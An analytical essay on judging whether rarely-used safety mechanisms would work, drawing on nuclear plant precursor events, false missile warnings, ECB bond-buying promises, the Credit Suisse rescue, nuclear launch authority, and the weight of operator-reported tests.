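An obvious way to estimate the accident rate is to add the conditional probabilities of all the precursors and divide by the years of operation. This uses more of the record than counting accidents, of which there may be none, but the result can depend heavily on a few events. The two worst precursors on the NRC's list are a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California. Their conditional probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3, so these two events alone add 0.7 to the expected number of accidents. The American industry had one core-damage accident in that decade, which is weak evidence for the estimate because zero or two would also have been unsurprising.

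Adding up the conditional probabilities of an accident across past demands can count the same risk twice. Suppose 1,000 demands occur, the first safeguard fails in 1 out of 10, and the second fails in 1 out of 100. The expected number of accidents is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1. An analyst looking back would find about 100 occasions when the first safeguard failed and give each a 0.01 probability of an accident, which adds up to 1. If she also gives each of the 900 uneventful demands a probability of 0.001, because the first safeguard might have failed, she adds another 0.9, and the total is almost twice the true figure.

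Since 1988 the NRC has screened out uncomplicated shutdowns, which removes much of this overlap. But it did so because these events carry low risk, and a screened list isn't automatically a good basis for estimating an accident rate. *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) uses simulations to compare several proposed estimators. Simulation suits this comparison because the true accident rate is known, which it never is for a real industry.

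An estimate from precursors still depends on the model behind the conditional probabilities. NRC analysts estimated only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the 1977 event at Davis-Besse would have led to core damage. That may have been right for a reactor at low power with that crew, but a similar fault at Three Mile Island led to a partial meltdown.

### Getting more from a single event

Another approach is to study a few events in more detail instead of counting more of them. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn from very little experience. One method is to treat an event as a detailed story and ask people with different expertise to interpret it. Another, which Flight Safety Foundation (2022) explains in restating the paper's argument, is to break the event into many smaller ones. A near miss at a power plant might include dozens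 of alarms, phone calls and valve movements, each of which went well or badly. An organisation can also learn from accidents that didn't happen by imagining how the event might have gone. The NRC's conditional probabilities are a numerical version of this method.

March and colleagues noted that near misses are ambiguous. When a pilot avoids a collision, that is evidence both of the danger and of pilots' ability to deal with it. March and colleagues also distinguished between agreeing on an interpretation and having the right one. Everyone in a company might agree that a near miss was a triumph and still have learned the wrong thing from it.

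Dividing one event into dozens of observations doesn't produce dozens of independent trials, because the observations are made under largely the same conditions. Repeating a brake test ten times in one afternoon has the same problem. The observations are more useful for learning how a mechanism failed than for estimating how often it will fail.

The number of near misses recorded also depends on who reports them and how. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes an American system that lets pilots report incidents confidentially and gives them limited protection from penalties. The reports are detailed, but their number depends on pilots' incentives to report, so a rise doesn't mean flying has become more dangerous. Automatic monitoring gives steadier counts but less explanation. According to Georgetown University, monitoring at New York's Kennedy airport recorded 148,883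 interactions in one month, including eight in which aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision. There were no taxiway collisions that month.

Organisations may also define errors in a way that excludes some dangers. In an example from Tamuz, air traffic controllers didn't report a near miss over New York's La Guardia airport because it did not meet the formal definition of an error. Even a good report can fail to lead to change. Experienced pilots reported almost losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s while following at the prescribed distance. Their reports didn't reach the officials who could have changed the rules, and no one acted until after several accidents.

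### Why near misses make people bolder

People who survive a near miss often conclude that the danger was smaller than they had thought. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested this in two sets of experiments about space missions.

In one study, students, NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. The decisions were the same each time, and luck separated the near miss from the failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one who failed.

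In the second set of experiments, participants chose between a safer course and a riskier one, such as driving a Mars rover through bad weather. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on failures but gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier course.

This would be reasonable if the near misses were strong evidence that the risk was low. But if the failure figure came from 100 earlier drives, ten of which failed, three more drives without a failure would lower the estimate only from 10 to 9.7 per cent, which would hardly justify a change of plan. Dillon and Tinsley considered such updating as an explanation. They concluded that participants felt safer without necessarily believing that the probability of failure had fallen, and that this feeling influenced their choices more than the number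 did.

A choice on paper has no consequences for the participant, so the experiments can't show how large the effect is among people who run real equipment. But Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite some evidence from outside the laboratory. A 1978 field study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues suggested that people who had escaped flood damage by luck later let their insurance lapse.

Foam had broken off the space shuttle's fuel tank and struck the craft on many flights before a strike fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003. According to The New Atlantis' *If the Reagan Airport crash was “waiting to happen”*, NASA decided against a spacewalk to inspect the damage partly because such strikes had come to seem routine and survivable. Each safe landing was some evidence that the heat shield could withstand foam, but much weaker evidence that it could withstand a larger piece hitting a more fragile part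 of the wing.

People's response to a near miss depends on how it is described. In later experiments about hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became more cautious when the description stressed how nearly the damage had happened, for example by mentioning a tree that fell on a neighbour's car. Outsiders should therefore give little weight to an operator's growing confidence after a series of near misses, and more to what the operator repaired or changed after each one.

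### Two failures at Salem

In February 1983 the automatic shutdown system at unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed twice in four days. A reactor shuts down when its control rods drop into the core. At Salem, the current that held the rods up ran through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either breaker would have dropped them.

On 22 February the water level in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system signaled both breakers to open, but neither did. An operator happened to order a manual shutdown about three seconds later, according to the NRC's summary, and the rods dropped. The reactor had shut down when it should have, so the staff thought the automatic system had worked, and they restarted the reactor.

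On 25 February the same thing happened at 12 per cent power. This time the operators took longer to act, roughly 25 seconds, and the failure was obvious. Engineers then checked the computer's time-stamped record of the earlier shutdown and found that the breakers had failed that day too.

The manual control worked because it used a second device in each breaker. The automatic signal relied on a single device in each breaker that released a latch when its voltage dropped. This device had jammed in both breakers. Maintenance had been poor and had not followed the manufacturer's advice. If each breaker failed independently once in 1,000 demands, the chance of both failing on two consecutive demands would be one in a trillion, so a shared cause is a far better explanation.

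The NRC gives the event a conditional probability of core damage of 1 in 200. The low power gave the operators much more time than they would have had at full power. After the failures, the NRC required plants of this type to connect the automatic signal to the second device as well.

The first failure shows how easily a failure can be recorded as a success. If a plant had recorded ten successful automatic shutdowns, including the one on 22 February, correcting that entry would double the failure chance estimated by the rule of succession. An outsider should ask which device or person stopped each event, since an event can end well even when the automatic system fails.

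### The warning from Ignalina

The Soviet RBMK reactor had a more serious fault. In some conditions, its emergency shutdown could briefly increase the power. Engineers discovered this in 1983 while testing the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, before it went into regular service.

Most of the control rods had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a rod was fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with water below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the nuclear reaction there sped up until the absorbing part arrived. This made little difference with a few rods, but it could be dangerous if nearly all the rods started from the top and much of the power was coming from the bottom of the core.

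The designers told other plants about the effect and proposed limiting how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but the plants did not make the change. INSAG, an international group of nuclear safety advisers, wrote in 1992 that there was apparently a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

During a low-power test at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the operators had withdrawn nearly all of the reactor's 211 control rods. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods began to move in, but full insertion took about 18 seconds. Within a few seconds, the power surged and destroyed the reactor. Specialists still disagree about how much other causes, such as steam forming in the cooling channels, contributed. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) considered that the shutdown may well have been the decisive factor.

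No number of successful shutdowns would have predicted the failure at Chernobyl. RBMK reactors had shut down safely many times, but with more rods already in the core, so those shutdowns were not comparable to the one at Chernobyl. The Ignalina result was more informative than all of them because it revealed a physical mechanism present in every RBMK reactor. Someone who knew about the mechanism could have calculated when it would be dangerous. Judging the Ignalina test by its outcome, as a success with an odd reading, would have missed its significance.

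The operators at Chernobyl had no reason to think that the button meant to stop the reactor could make things worse. They had broken some operating rules, but neither their training nor their procedures had warned them of this danger.

### False warnings of a missile attack

Real events have partly tested the safeguards against starting a nuclear war by mistake several times. In each case below, a warning system reported an attack that wasn't happening, and people had to recognise the error before anyone acted on the warning.

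| Date | Cause of the warning | Main reason people rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, United States | A simulated Soviet attack, meant for testing, appeared on live displays | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| 3 and 6 June 1980, United States | A faulty computer chip put false numbers of missiles into messages | The numbers made no sense, and the sensors showed no missiles |
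| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | A satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the new system and doubted that an attack would begin with five missiles |

The American alarms tested the sensors, the officers who compared them, and the telephone conferences that brought commanders together, and all three worked. Some forces also began to respond. Fighter aircraft took off in 1979, and bomber crews started their engines in June 1980. But the alarms ended before a president had to decide anything, so they provided no evidence about how a president would judge an ambiguous warning within minutes or whether officers would obey an order to launch. They also did not show that the systems would detect a real attack, because no attack took place.

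The Soviet alarm tested less of the system, and its outcome depended more on one person. Ground radars could not have confirmed the missiles until they came over the horizon, so Petrov had to report his judgement without radar evidence. His reasoning was good, but his success is weak evidence that other officers would have reasoned the same way.

Those who think the safeguards worked have a reasonable case. They expect false alarms and see the safeguards as the way to catch them. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the American alarms in 1980 and concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had correctly judged the machines' information to be false. The officers had independent sensors to consult, and each alarm led to improvements. After the 1979 alarm, for example, the warning centre moved its software testing to a separate site.

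The political scientist Scott Sagan read the same history more pessimistically in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argued that complicated systems produce unforeseen combinations of failures, and that adding safeguards can create new ones. For example, the 1979 alarm came from software used to test the warning system, and in 1980 the faulty chip corrupted messages sent routinely to show that communications were working. Sagan also found that military organisations had strong reasons to treat close calls as proof of safety. Tamuz cites him for the related point that layers of protection can hide signs of danger from the people who rely on them.

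Counting false warnings can't settle this disagreement. Four false warnings without a disaster would give a 1/6 chance of failure at the next one. American warning centres also handled thousands of minor alerts in these years, and including them would make that chance tiny. But most of the minor alerts were easy to dismiss, so they aren't exchangeable with the serious ones. The serious ones also differed from one another in what stopped them.

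Sagan's argument seems stronger for crises than for calm periods. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm every 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, and nearly always detects a real attack. In a calm period, an officer might put the chance of an attack in a given hour at 1 in 10 million. By Bayes' rule, an alarm would raise this to only about 0.1 per cent. In a severe crisis, she might put the chance at 1 in 1,000, and the same alarm would raise it to about 91 per cent. The belief that an attack is unlikely is therefore a safeguard, and a crisis weakens it while also putting forces on alert.

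The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 came when few people expected a war. Petrov's alarm is better evidence because it came at a more tense time, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. Sagan also describes a false warning during the Cuban missile crisis. On 28 October 1962 a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida, because a test tape was running when a satellite came over the horizon. The United States did not retaliate, so the safeguards held even in a crisis, but the sensors did not correct the mistake in time. Officers learned that the report was false only when the predicted moment of impact passed and nothing exploded.

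## Mechanisms that someone must decide to use

The officers who received false warnings of a missile attack had to decide not to act. With most safety mechanisms, the greater danger is that people act too late or not at all. Maui, in Hawaii, has about 80 outdoor warning sirens, which the state tests every month. On 8 August 2023, a wildfire destroyed much of the town of Lahaina and killed 102 people, and nobody sounded the sirens. The head of the county's emergency agency later defended this decision, saying that residents associated the sirens with tsunamis and might have fled uphill, towards the fire. He may have been right, but residents could not have learned from the monthly tests what he would decide.

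If each of the four steps from recognising an emergency to stopping it has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that the mechanism works is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

Equipment that never broke would raise this only to 73 per cent. Equipment tests provide no evidence about whether anyone will trigger the mechanism, because the technician in each test has already decided to press the button.

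### Predicting a decision

Suppose an official thinks that an emergency is real with probability p. Acting on a false alarm costs C, and failing to act in a real emergency costs H. Acting has the lower expected cost when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

If a missed emergency would harm the public 99 times as much as a false alarm, the person deciding whether to use the mechanism should act once the probability of a real emergency reaches 1 per cent. But she may consider the harm to herself instead. She would take all the blame for a false alarm but share the blame for a disaster with many others. If the two are equally bad for her, she will wait until the probability reaches 50 per cent. Emergencies usually become clearer with time, so the mechanism could start hours late even if nobody was careless or confused.

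Outsiders can often find out who has the authority to act, because laws and procedures name that person. They should also count how many people must agree, because three people who would each agree 90 per cent of the time, independently of one another, would all agree only 73 per cent of the time. It is harder to find out how much an official stands to lose by acting, but she will probably act sooner if she can reverse her decision the next morning than if she has to wipe out a bank's shareholders. She can also delay more easily when the trigger is a phrase she must interpret, such as "serious disturbance", than when it is a measurement, such as a water level.

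The most useful evidence is how the same people, or their predecessors under the same rules, acted in smaller crises. Banks that avoid the Federal Reserve's discount window in a mild funding shortage, for fear of looking weak, may well hesitate to use it in a severe one. A drill that includes the real decision-makers can show whether they know their powers and can reach each other at night. Drills are less informative about whether they would be willing to act, because using the mechanism in a drill has no consequences for them.

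### The European Central Bank's promise to buy bonds

The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area, has a mechanism that consists almost entirely of decisions. In July 2012 the yield on Spain's ten-year bonds, roughly what the government would pay to borrow, passed 7.5 per cent. Cœuré (2013), a member of the ECB's Executive Board, said in his speech *Outright Monetary Transactions, one year on* that investors had begun to fear that countries would leave the euro and repay their debts in a weaker currency. They were demanding about 5 percentage points more interest to lend to Spain for two years than to lend to Germany, and about 4 more to lend to Italy. He argued that neither Spain's nor Italy's finances had worsened nearly enough to explain this.

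On 26 July 2012 the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Six weeks later, the ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) gave the details. Under Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), the ECB would buy a troubled government's bonds from investors, concentrating on those with one to three years left to run. It set no advance limit on the amount. In a default it would accept the same treatment as private creditors, so that they would not have to wait for it to be repaid first. It would also withdraw as much money from the banking system as the purchases put in.

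The country first had to accept a programme of economic reforms from the euro area's rescue fund, and the ECB wanted the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to help design and monitor it. Even then, the ECB's Governing Council would decide "in full discretion" whether to buy. At least three groups therefore had to agree: the government that needed help, the other euro-area governments, and the Governing Council.

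The ECB deliberately made the first of these decisions unpleasant. Cœuré pointed out that a government in a reform programme loses much of its control over economic policy, and that governments had asked for such programmes only when they could not avoid it. This discourages governments from borrowing recklessly in the hope of a rescue, but it also makes them more likely to apply late or not at all. Spain's government spent the autumn of 2012 considering whether to apply and never did.

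### How an unused promise can stop a panic

A simple example shows why the programme might work without any purchases. Suppose a government has to refinance 100 of debt for one year and can afford to repay at most 106. If it defaults, its lenders get back 50. They can earn 2 per cent safely elsewhere, so if they are sure of repayment they charge 2 per cent, and the government repays 102 without trouble. If they think it will default with probability d, they need an interest rate r that satisfies

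(1 − d)(1 + r) + 0.5d = 1.02

At d = 10 per cent, r is 7.8 per cent. The government would then owe 107.8, which it can't pay, so the lenders' fear of a default causes one. In this example a panic starts whenever lenders put the chance of default above about 7 per cent. The government's finances are the same in both cases, and only the lenders' expectations differ.

Now suppose a central bank promises to provide the money at 4 per cent if nobody else will. The government can repay 104, so lenders have no reason to fear a default and go back to charging 2 per cent, without the central bank buying anything.

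The promise does this only under two conditions. The government must be able to repay at the central bank's rate, since otherwise the central bank merely takes over the loss. Lenders must also believe the promise, and half-belief is not enough. A lender who sees all the others leaving will stay only if she puts the chance of a rescue at 93 per cent or higher, because anything lower leaves a chance of default above 7 per cent. (A real government refinances only part of its debt each year, so it can bear high rates for longer than this one.)

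Yields fell after the three announcements of July, August and September 2012. Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza compared yields around those dates with what they would have expected from other economic news, and estimated in a 2014 study that the announcements lowered Italian and Spanish two-year yields by about 2 percentage points and left German and French ones unchanged. Paul De Grauwe and Yuemei Ji noted in 2013 that the gaps between countries' yields had narrowed most where they had been widest, although government debt was still growing faster than these economies. Easing panic explains that pattern better than an improvement in public finances does.

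### What investors' calm is evidence of

The extra interest that investors demand is roughly the product of three things:

extra interest ≈ P(panic) × P(no effective rescue) × share lost in a default

If investors expect to lose half their money in a default, an extra 1 percentage point of interest implies a 2 per cent chance of default. They might expect a 20 per cent chance of a panic and a 90 per cent chance of a rescue if one occurs, or a 4 per cent chance of a panic and a 50 per cent chance of a rescue. Observers can infer only the product of the chance of a panic and the chance that no rescue follows, as with an accident-free record.

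Yields fell sharply within days of the announcements, which suggests that investors thought a rescue had become more likely, since the chance of a panic had no other obvious reason to drop so fast. But investors knew no more than the public did about how the council would vote, whether Spain's government would apply in time, or how many holders would have used the ECB's purchases as a chance to sell. Yields would have fallen in the same way if the ECB had been bluffing and everyone had believed it.

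There is better evidence on one of the four steps, buying the bonds. Between 2010 and 2012 the ECB bought more than 200 billion euros of troubled governments' bonds under an earlier programme, and it has since bought trillions of euros' worth of bonds under others, so its staff clearly know how to do it. The doubts are about whether the ECB would decide to buy and whether the purchases would be allowed to grow large enough.

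The courts took up the second of these. Peter Gauweiler, a German politician, and thousands of other citizens argued that the programme exceeded the ECB's powers and amounted to financing governments, which the European treaties forbid. In 2014 Germany's constitutional court largely agreed with them but asked the European Court of Justice for a ruling, its first such request. The European court upheld the programme in June 2015. By then, nearly three years after announcing the programme, the ECB had still not adopted the legal acts it needed to buy anything.

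The German court accepted the ruling a year later but set conditions for the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, to take part. Among other things, the ECB must limit the volume of purchases from the outset and must not announce purchases in advance. In 2012 the ECB had said only that it would set no limit beforehand, and an unpublished limit is compatible with that wording. Such a limit is harder to reconcile with what investors had understood, and someone would probably have gone back to court during a crisis to test it. The Bundesbank's president had voted against the programme and testified against it.

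The ECB has never used Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), according to an ECB transcript from December 2025. The transcript also includes a complaint that it is still partly unclear how the bank would activate its emergency tools.

### A second instrument, and France in 2026

In July 2022, when interest rates and Italy's borrowing costs were rising, the European Central Bank (ECB) announced the Transmission Protection Instrument (TPI). It allows the ECB to buy a country's bonds if they have one to ten years left to run. The country doesn't need a reform programme, but the ECB checks whether it follows the European Union's budget rules, has no severe economic imbalances, can sustain its debt and pursues sound policies. The trigger is "unwarranted, disorderly" market movement, according to an ECB speech of December 2025 published by the Bank for International Settlements.

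Removing the reform programme made the decision easier for governments, but the new trigger requires more judgement from the ECB because market yields alone do not show whether a rise is unwarranted. When Italy's ten-year yield stood at 4.68 per cent in September 2022, policymakers saw no need to act. investingLive's *ECB policymakers see no need to activate emergency bond program for Italy* (2022) remarked that the bank had stayed vague about what would make it act.

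France has since provided a harder case. The interest rate on its ten-year bonds exceeded Germany's by 0.92 percentage points at the time of the ECB's September 2026 meeting and by 1.67 in late October, according to EconoTimes' *French Bond Premium Over Germany Reaches 167 Basis Points Before ECB Decision* (2026). Reuters' *French debt risk premium reaches euro zone sovereign crisis levels* (2026) called this gap a 15-year high and linked it to street protests and doubts about France's ability to repair its public finances. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, said on 6 October that the turbulence was not yet serious enough for anyone to need to consider the emergency tool (APA, *Frankreich derzeit kein Fall für ein EZB-Notprogramm*, 2026). The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, insisted that the French government had to act first, according to Euronews' *Could France's bond turmoil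 force the ECB's hand?* (2026).

The ECB had never used the TPI when Yang (2026) reviewed the bank's options in early October for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It bought no bonds for monetary policy purposes in 2025, according to the ECB's *Feedback on the input provided by the European Parliament* (2026). In mid-November 2026, Bentzien (2026) reported in *EZB* that the bank regarded France's higher yields as a reflection of how investors saw the risk. That is close to calling the yields warranted, which would make purchases hard to justify.

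It is therefore debatable whether the ECB has ignored a demand. Yang quotes Piet Christiansen, a strategist at Danske Bank, who found the rise reasonable given France's deficit and politics. If it was reasonable, the ECB was right not to use the mechanism. Buying would also have conflicted with the ECB's main task, because inflation was approaching 4 per cent and the bank had raised interest rates in June and September. Analysts at Bloomberg thought the ECB would act if the trouble spread to other countries, which had not yet clearly happened.

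The economist Robin Brooks expects a rescue whatever the rules permit. In *How the ECB Will Help France* (2026), he argues that high-debt countries have made any government default look like a threat to the euro, and that the ECB will invent another programme if the TPI doesn't fit. The record gives his view considerable support. The ECB created new ways to buy government bonds in 2010, 2012, 2020 and 2022. On 12 March 2020 Lagarde said that the bank was not there to narrow the gaps between countries' yields, but six days later it announced 750 billion euros of purchases. So officials' reluctance in October 2026 is weak evidence about what they would do in a full panic. The main difference from 2020 is inflation, which was low then. Inflation was above 8 per cent when the ECB announced a new tool in July 2022, but the bank didn't have to use it.

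If Brooks is right, someone who owns French bonds can be fairly confident of a rescue and still doubt that it will come through the TPI. The chance that a particular mechanism works can be very different from the chance that somebody deals with the emergency.

### Credit Suisse

In March 2023, Swiss authorities had a mechanism for handling the failure of a large bank but chose not to use it. Governments had agreed on the mechanism after the financial crisis of 2008 to avoid using taxpayers' money. In *resolution*, regulators take control of the bank. In a *bail-in*, they wipe out its shareholders and turn its bonds into new shares, so that investors pay for its losses and restore its capital. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, wrote the international standard. Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, was the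 standard's first test on a bank of global importance.

Customers withdrew up to 15 billion francs a day from Credit Suisse in early October 2022, and began another run in March after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had been preparing since the summer. According to the FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), FINMA had valued the bank twice and agreed a timetable with foreign regulators, and on Saturday 18 March it sent them near-final legal documents. It could have carried out the bail-in on the Sunday, turning more than 50 billion francs of bonds into shares. Credit Suisse would then have reopened on Monday with capital of about 44 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, roughly three times what large banks usually hold.

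On the Sunday, the authorities chose a takeover by UBS, the largest Swiss bank. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs, whereas a bail-in would have left them with nothing. The state guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses beyond the first 5 billion, and the central bank offered up to 200 billion in new loans. FINMA had Credit Suisse cancel about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds. An emergency decree took away the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the merger.

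The authorities preferred a merger mainly because it would give customers and markets certainty immediately. They doubted that a bail-in could end a crisis of confidence. That was a serious concern, because Credit Suisse already met its capital requirements but was failing as customers withdrew their money. Extra capital might not have brought them back. The FSB lists other suggested reasons, including the danger that losses on Credit Suisse's bonds would spread to other banks and the risk of problems in carrying out the bail-in. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said the following week that the plan was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage.

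The FSB concluded that the plan was executable and that the episode did not prove the procedure unworkable. Foreign regulators had told it that they were ready to support a bail-in and confident that it could be done. The FSB had written the standard, so it had an interest in this conclusion. Its evidence is mostly about whether officials could have completed the bail-in over the weekend. It says less about whether customers would have stayed afterwards, and acknowledges that the effect on markets was uncertain. The FSB also found legal problems in converting bonds across borders that still needed work, and the plan relied on a 100-billion-franc loan facility that would have required an emergency law.

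FINMA says that it would have gone ahead with the bail-in if the merger talks had failed. If so, the chance that officials use such a plan is

P(no preferred alternative) × P(they go through with it, given no alternative)

In March 2023 UBS, a bigger domestic bank, was available to buy Credit Suisse, so officials did not test whether a bail-in would work. Smaller cases in Europe suggest that officials do use resolution when it suits them. In June 2017 the euro area's resolution authority took over Banco Popular in Spain and sold it overnight for one euro. Later that month Italy closed two banks in the Veneto region outside that procedure, using several billion euros of public money. Switzerland now has no domestic bank large enough to buy UBS, so officials are more likely to use a bail-in if UBS fails, but that does not improve the bail-in's chance of working.

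In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry blamed the collapse mainly on Credit Suisse's managers and credited the authorities with averting a global financial crisis. But it criticised FINMA for letting the bank operate with less capital than the normal rules required, and the government for being slow to create a legal basis for public loans to a bank in resolution. It also found that senior officials had held important meetings without minutes. In October 2025, a Swiss court ruled that FINMA had lacked a legal basis for cancelling the 16 billion francs of bonds, and FINMA appealed. Neither the inquiry nor the court could establish whether a bail-in would have restored confidence, because the authorities did not attempt one.

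### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver described a harder version of the problem in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when ordered and never to be used without an order. Feaver called this the *always/never dilemma*, because measures that serve one aim often harm the other. A lock that opens only with a code from headquarters prevents an unauthorised launch, but it also prevents an authorised one if an attack has destroyed headquarters. The ECB accepted a milder version of this trade-off when it made its bond purchases conditional on reforms.

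Suppose each officer has a 95 per cent chance of carrying out a valid order and a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to launch without one. If two officers must act together and decide independently, the chance of an unauthorised launch falls to one in a million, but the chance that they carry out a valid order also falls, to about 90 per cent.

The designers of the American land-based missile force eased this trade-off by adding crews. A squadron has five underground launch centres, each with two officers, and any two centres can launch all the squadron's missiles. If each crew would obey with probability 0.6, the chance that at least two of the five do so is

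1 − 0.4⁵ − 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.91

This is reassuring for a planner who worries that crews will be dead or unwilling, but bad news for anyone who counts on crews to refuse an order they should not obey, because stopping the launch takes refusals from at least four of the five. Under the same assumption, the chance of that is only 9 per cent. If all five would decide alike, because they have had the same training and receive the same message, the chance is 40 per cent.

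### Whether officers would refuse

Under American military law, service members must obey lawful orders. They may presume that an order is lawful, and they disobey at their own risk. The presumption doesn't cover a plainly illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Someone who obeys an order that a person of ordinary sense would know is unlawful can't use the order as a defence in court. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court treats any order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

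This duty is hard to carry out in a launch centre. The crew receives a coded message that shows whether the order is authentic but doesn't give the reasons for it. The officers don't know the targets either, so they have almost nothing on which to base a legal judgement. Only the few senior officers who might speak to the president could make one. The president alone has the authority to order a launch, and no other official has a legal veto.

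In November 2017, two generals described how they would respond to an illegal order, a decision neither had ever faced. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee that he would have refused to proceed. When a senator asked what would have happened next, he said he didn't know. John Hyten, who commanded those forces at the time, said he would tell the president that the order was illegal and then help find a lawful alternative.

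Surveys have larger samples but the same weakness. Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso questioned 818 serving American troops in June 2025. About 80 per cent recognised a duty to disobey illegal orders, and 9 per cent said they would obey any order. But recognising the duty in a questionnaire is much easier than recognising an illegal order when it comes, and respondents risk no punishment for saying they would disobey.

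Experiments suggest that people overestimate their own independence. In a study Stanley Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 men obeyed an experimenter who told them to keep giving a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. In a variation where two other participants, secretly working with Milgram, refused first, only 4 of 40 continued to the end. The second result may be more useful here, since it implies that refusals are far from statistically independent and that officers who can talk to one another are more likely to refuse. However, Milgram's volunteers were civilians in a laboratory, whereas the armed forces select and train people to follow orders.

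The few real cases had different outcomes. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, the troops went in without him, and he spent years in prison. In August 1991 the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament during an attempted coup, which soon collapsed. The Soviet officers acted together, and they could see that the coup's leaders might lose. Those conditions would probably be missing in a nuclear emergency lasting minutes.

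Almost no recorded cases involve nuclear orders. Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, is often credited with opposing the use of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis, but witnesses' accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing it. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American major training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. His case is some evidence that officers who expressed doubt risked their careers, and that removing them left a missile force of people who had not raised that question.

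This evidence does not support much confidence in any estimate of the chance of refusal. For a senior officer facing a plainly illegal order, an outsider's estimate anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent would be hard to refute. The estimate should be much lower for a launch crew with an authentic order and no other information, because the crew would have no grounds for refusing.

### Letters of last resort

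Each new British prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the four submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles, telling them what to do if nobody is left to give orders. Each sealed letter is kept in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only if an attack has apparently destroyed the government and killed both the prime minister and a chosen deputy. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, the options include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement, and placing the submarine under an ally's command.

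Every step after the attack depends on somebody's judgement. The submarine's commander has to conclude from a lack of contact that the government has been destroyed, and one of the checks is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. He then has to follow the instructions in a letter left by the dead prime minister, and his crew has to obey him. The missile is the only part that anyone can test. British test launches in 2016 and 2024 both failed, though the US Navy has fired the same type of missile successfully more than 150 times.

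The letters can deter an attack without ordering retaliation, as long as a potential attacker thinks they might order it. Decades without an attack are therefore no evidence of what the letters say. Public statements are little help, because a prime minister who had ordered the commanders not to fire would have a strong reason to hide it.

When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened. The frankest evidence is what two politicians said after leaving office. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, said that he would have given the order if it had become necessary, and that he could never have forgiven himself. Denis Healey, who in the 1960s was among those who would have had to make the decision if the prime minister had died, said that he would not have retaliated.

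## What outsiders are shown, and how to weigh it

Callaghan and Healey could speak frankly because they had left office. An outsider usually depends on reports from people who still run the mechanism, carry out the tests themselves, and would suffer from bad news about it. Before she puts a reported result into any formula, she has to ask how likely she would be to read the same report if the mechanism were unsound.

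### How much a reported pass is worth

Suppose she thinks a mechanism is as likely to be sound as unsound. An independent inspector, who would report a pass for 95 per cent of sound mechanisms and 20 per cent of unsound ones, reports a pass. Bayes' rule gives

P(sound | reported pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.83

Now suppose the report comes from the operator, who chooses what to publish. Sound mechanisms still produce a published pass 95 per cent of the time, but unsound ones do so 70 per cent of the time:

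P(sound | reported pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 0.58

The inspector's report raises her estimate by 33 percentage points, while the operator's report raises it by only 8, even though the two reports may describe the same test in the same words.

An operator can publish a passed test of an unsound mechanism without writing anything false. If the mechanism passes one test in five, an operator who runs five independent tests has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one pass, and can publish only that. If a fault makes the mechanism fail the same test every time, repeating the test doesn't help, but the operator can still try easier tests until the mechanism passes one.

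The weight an outsider should give to a passed test depends on how many tests were run. One pass in one test raises the probability that the mechanism is sound to 0.83, as with the inspector. One pass in five tests lowers it to below 1 in 10,000, because a sound mechanism would produce that result only about 3 times in 100,000, while an unsound one would produce it 41 per cent of the time. "It passed a test" is true in both cases, so an outsider who can ask an operator only one question should ask how many tests there were.

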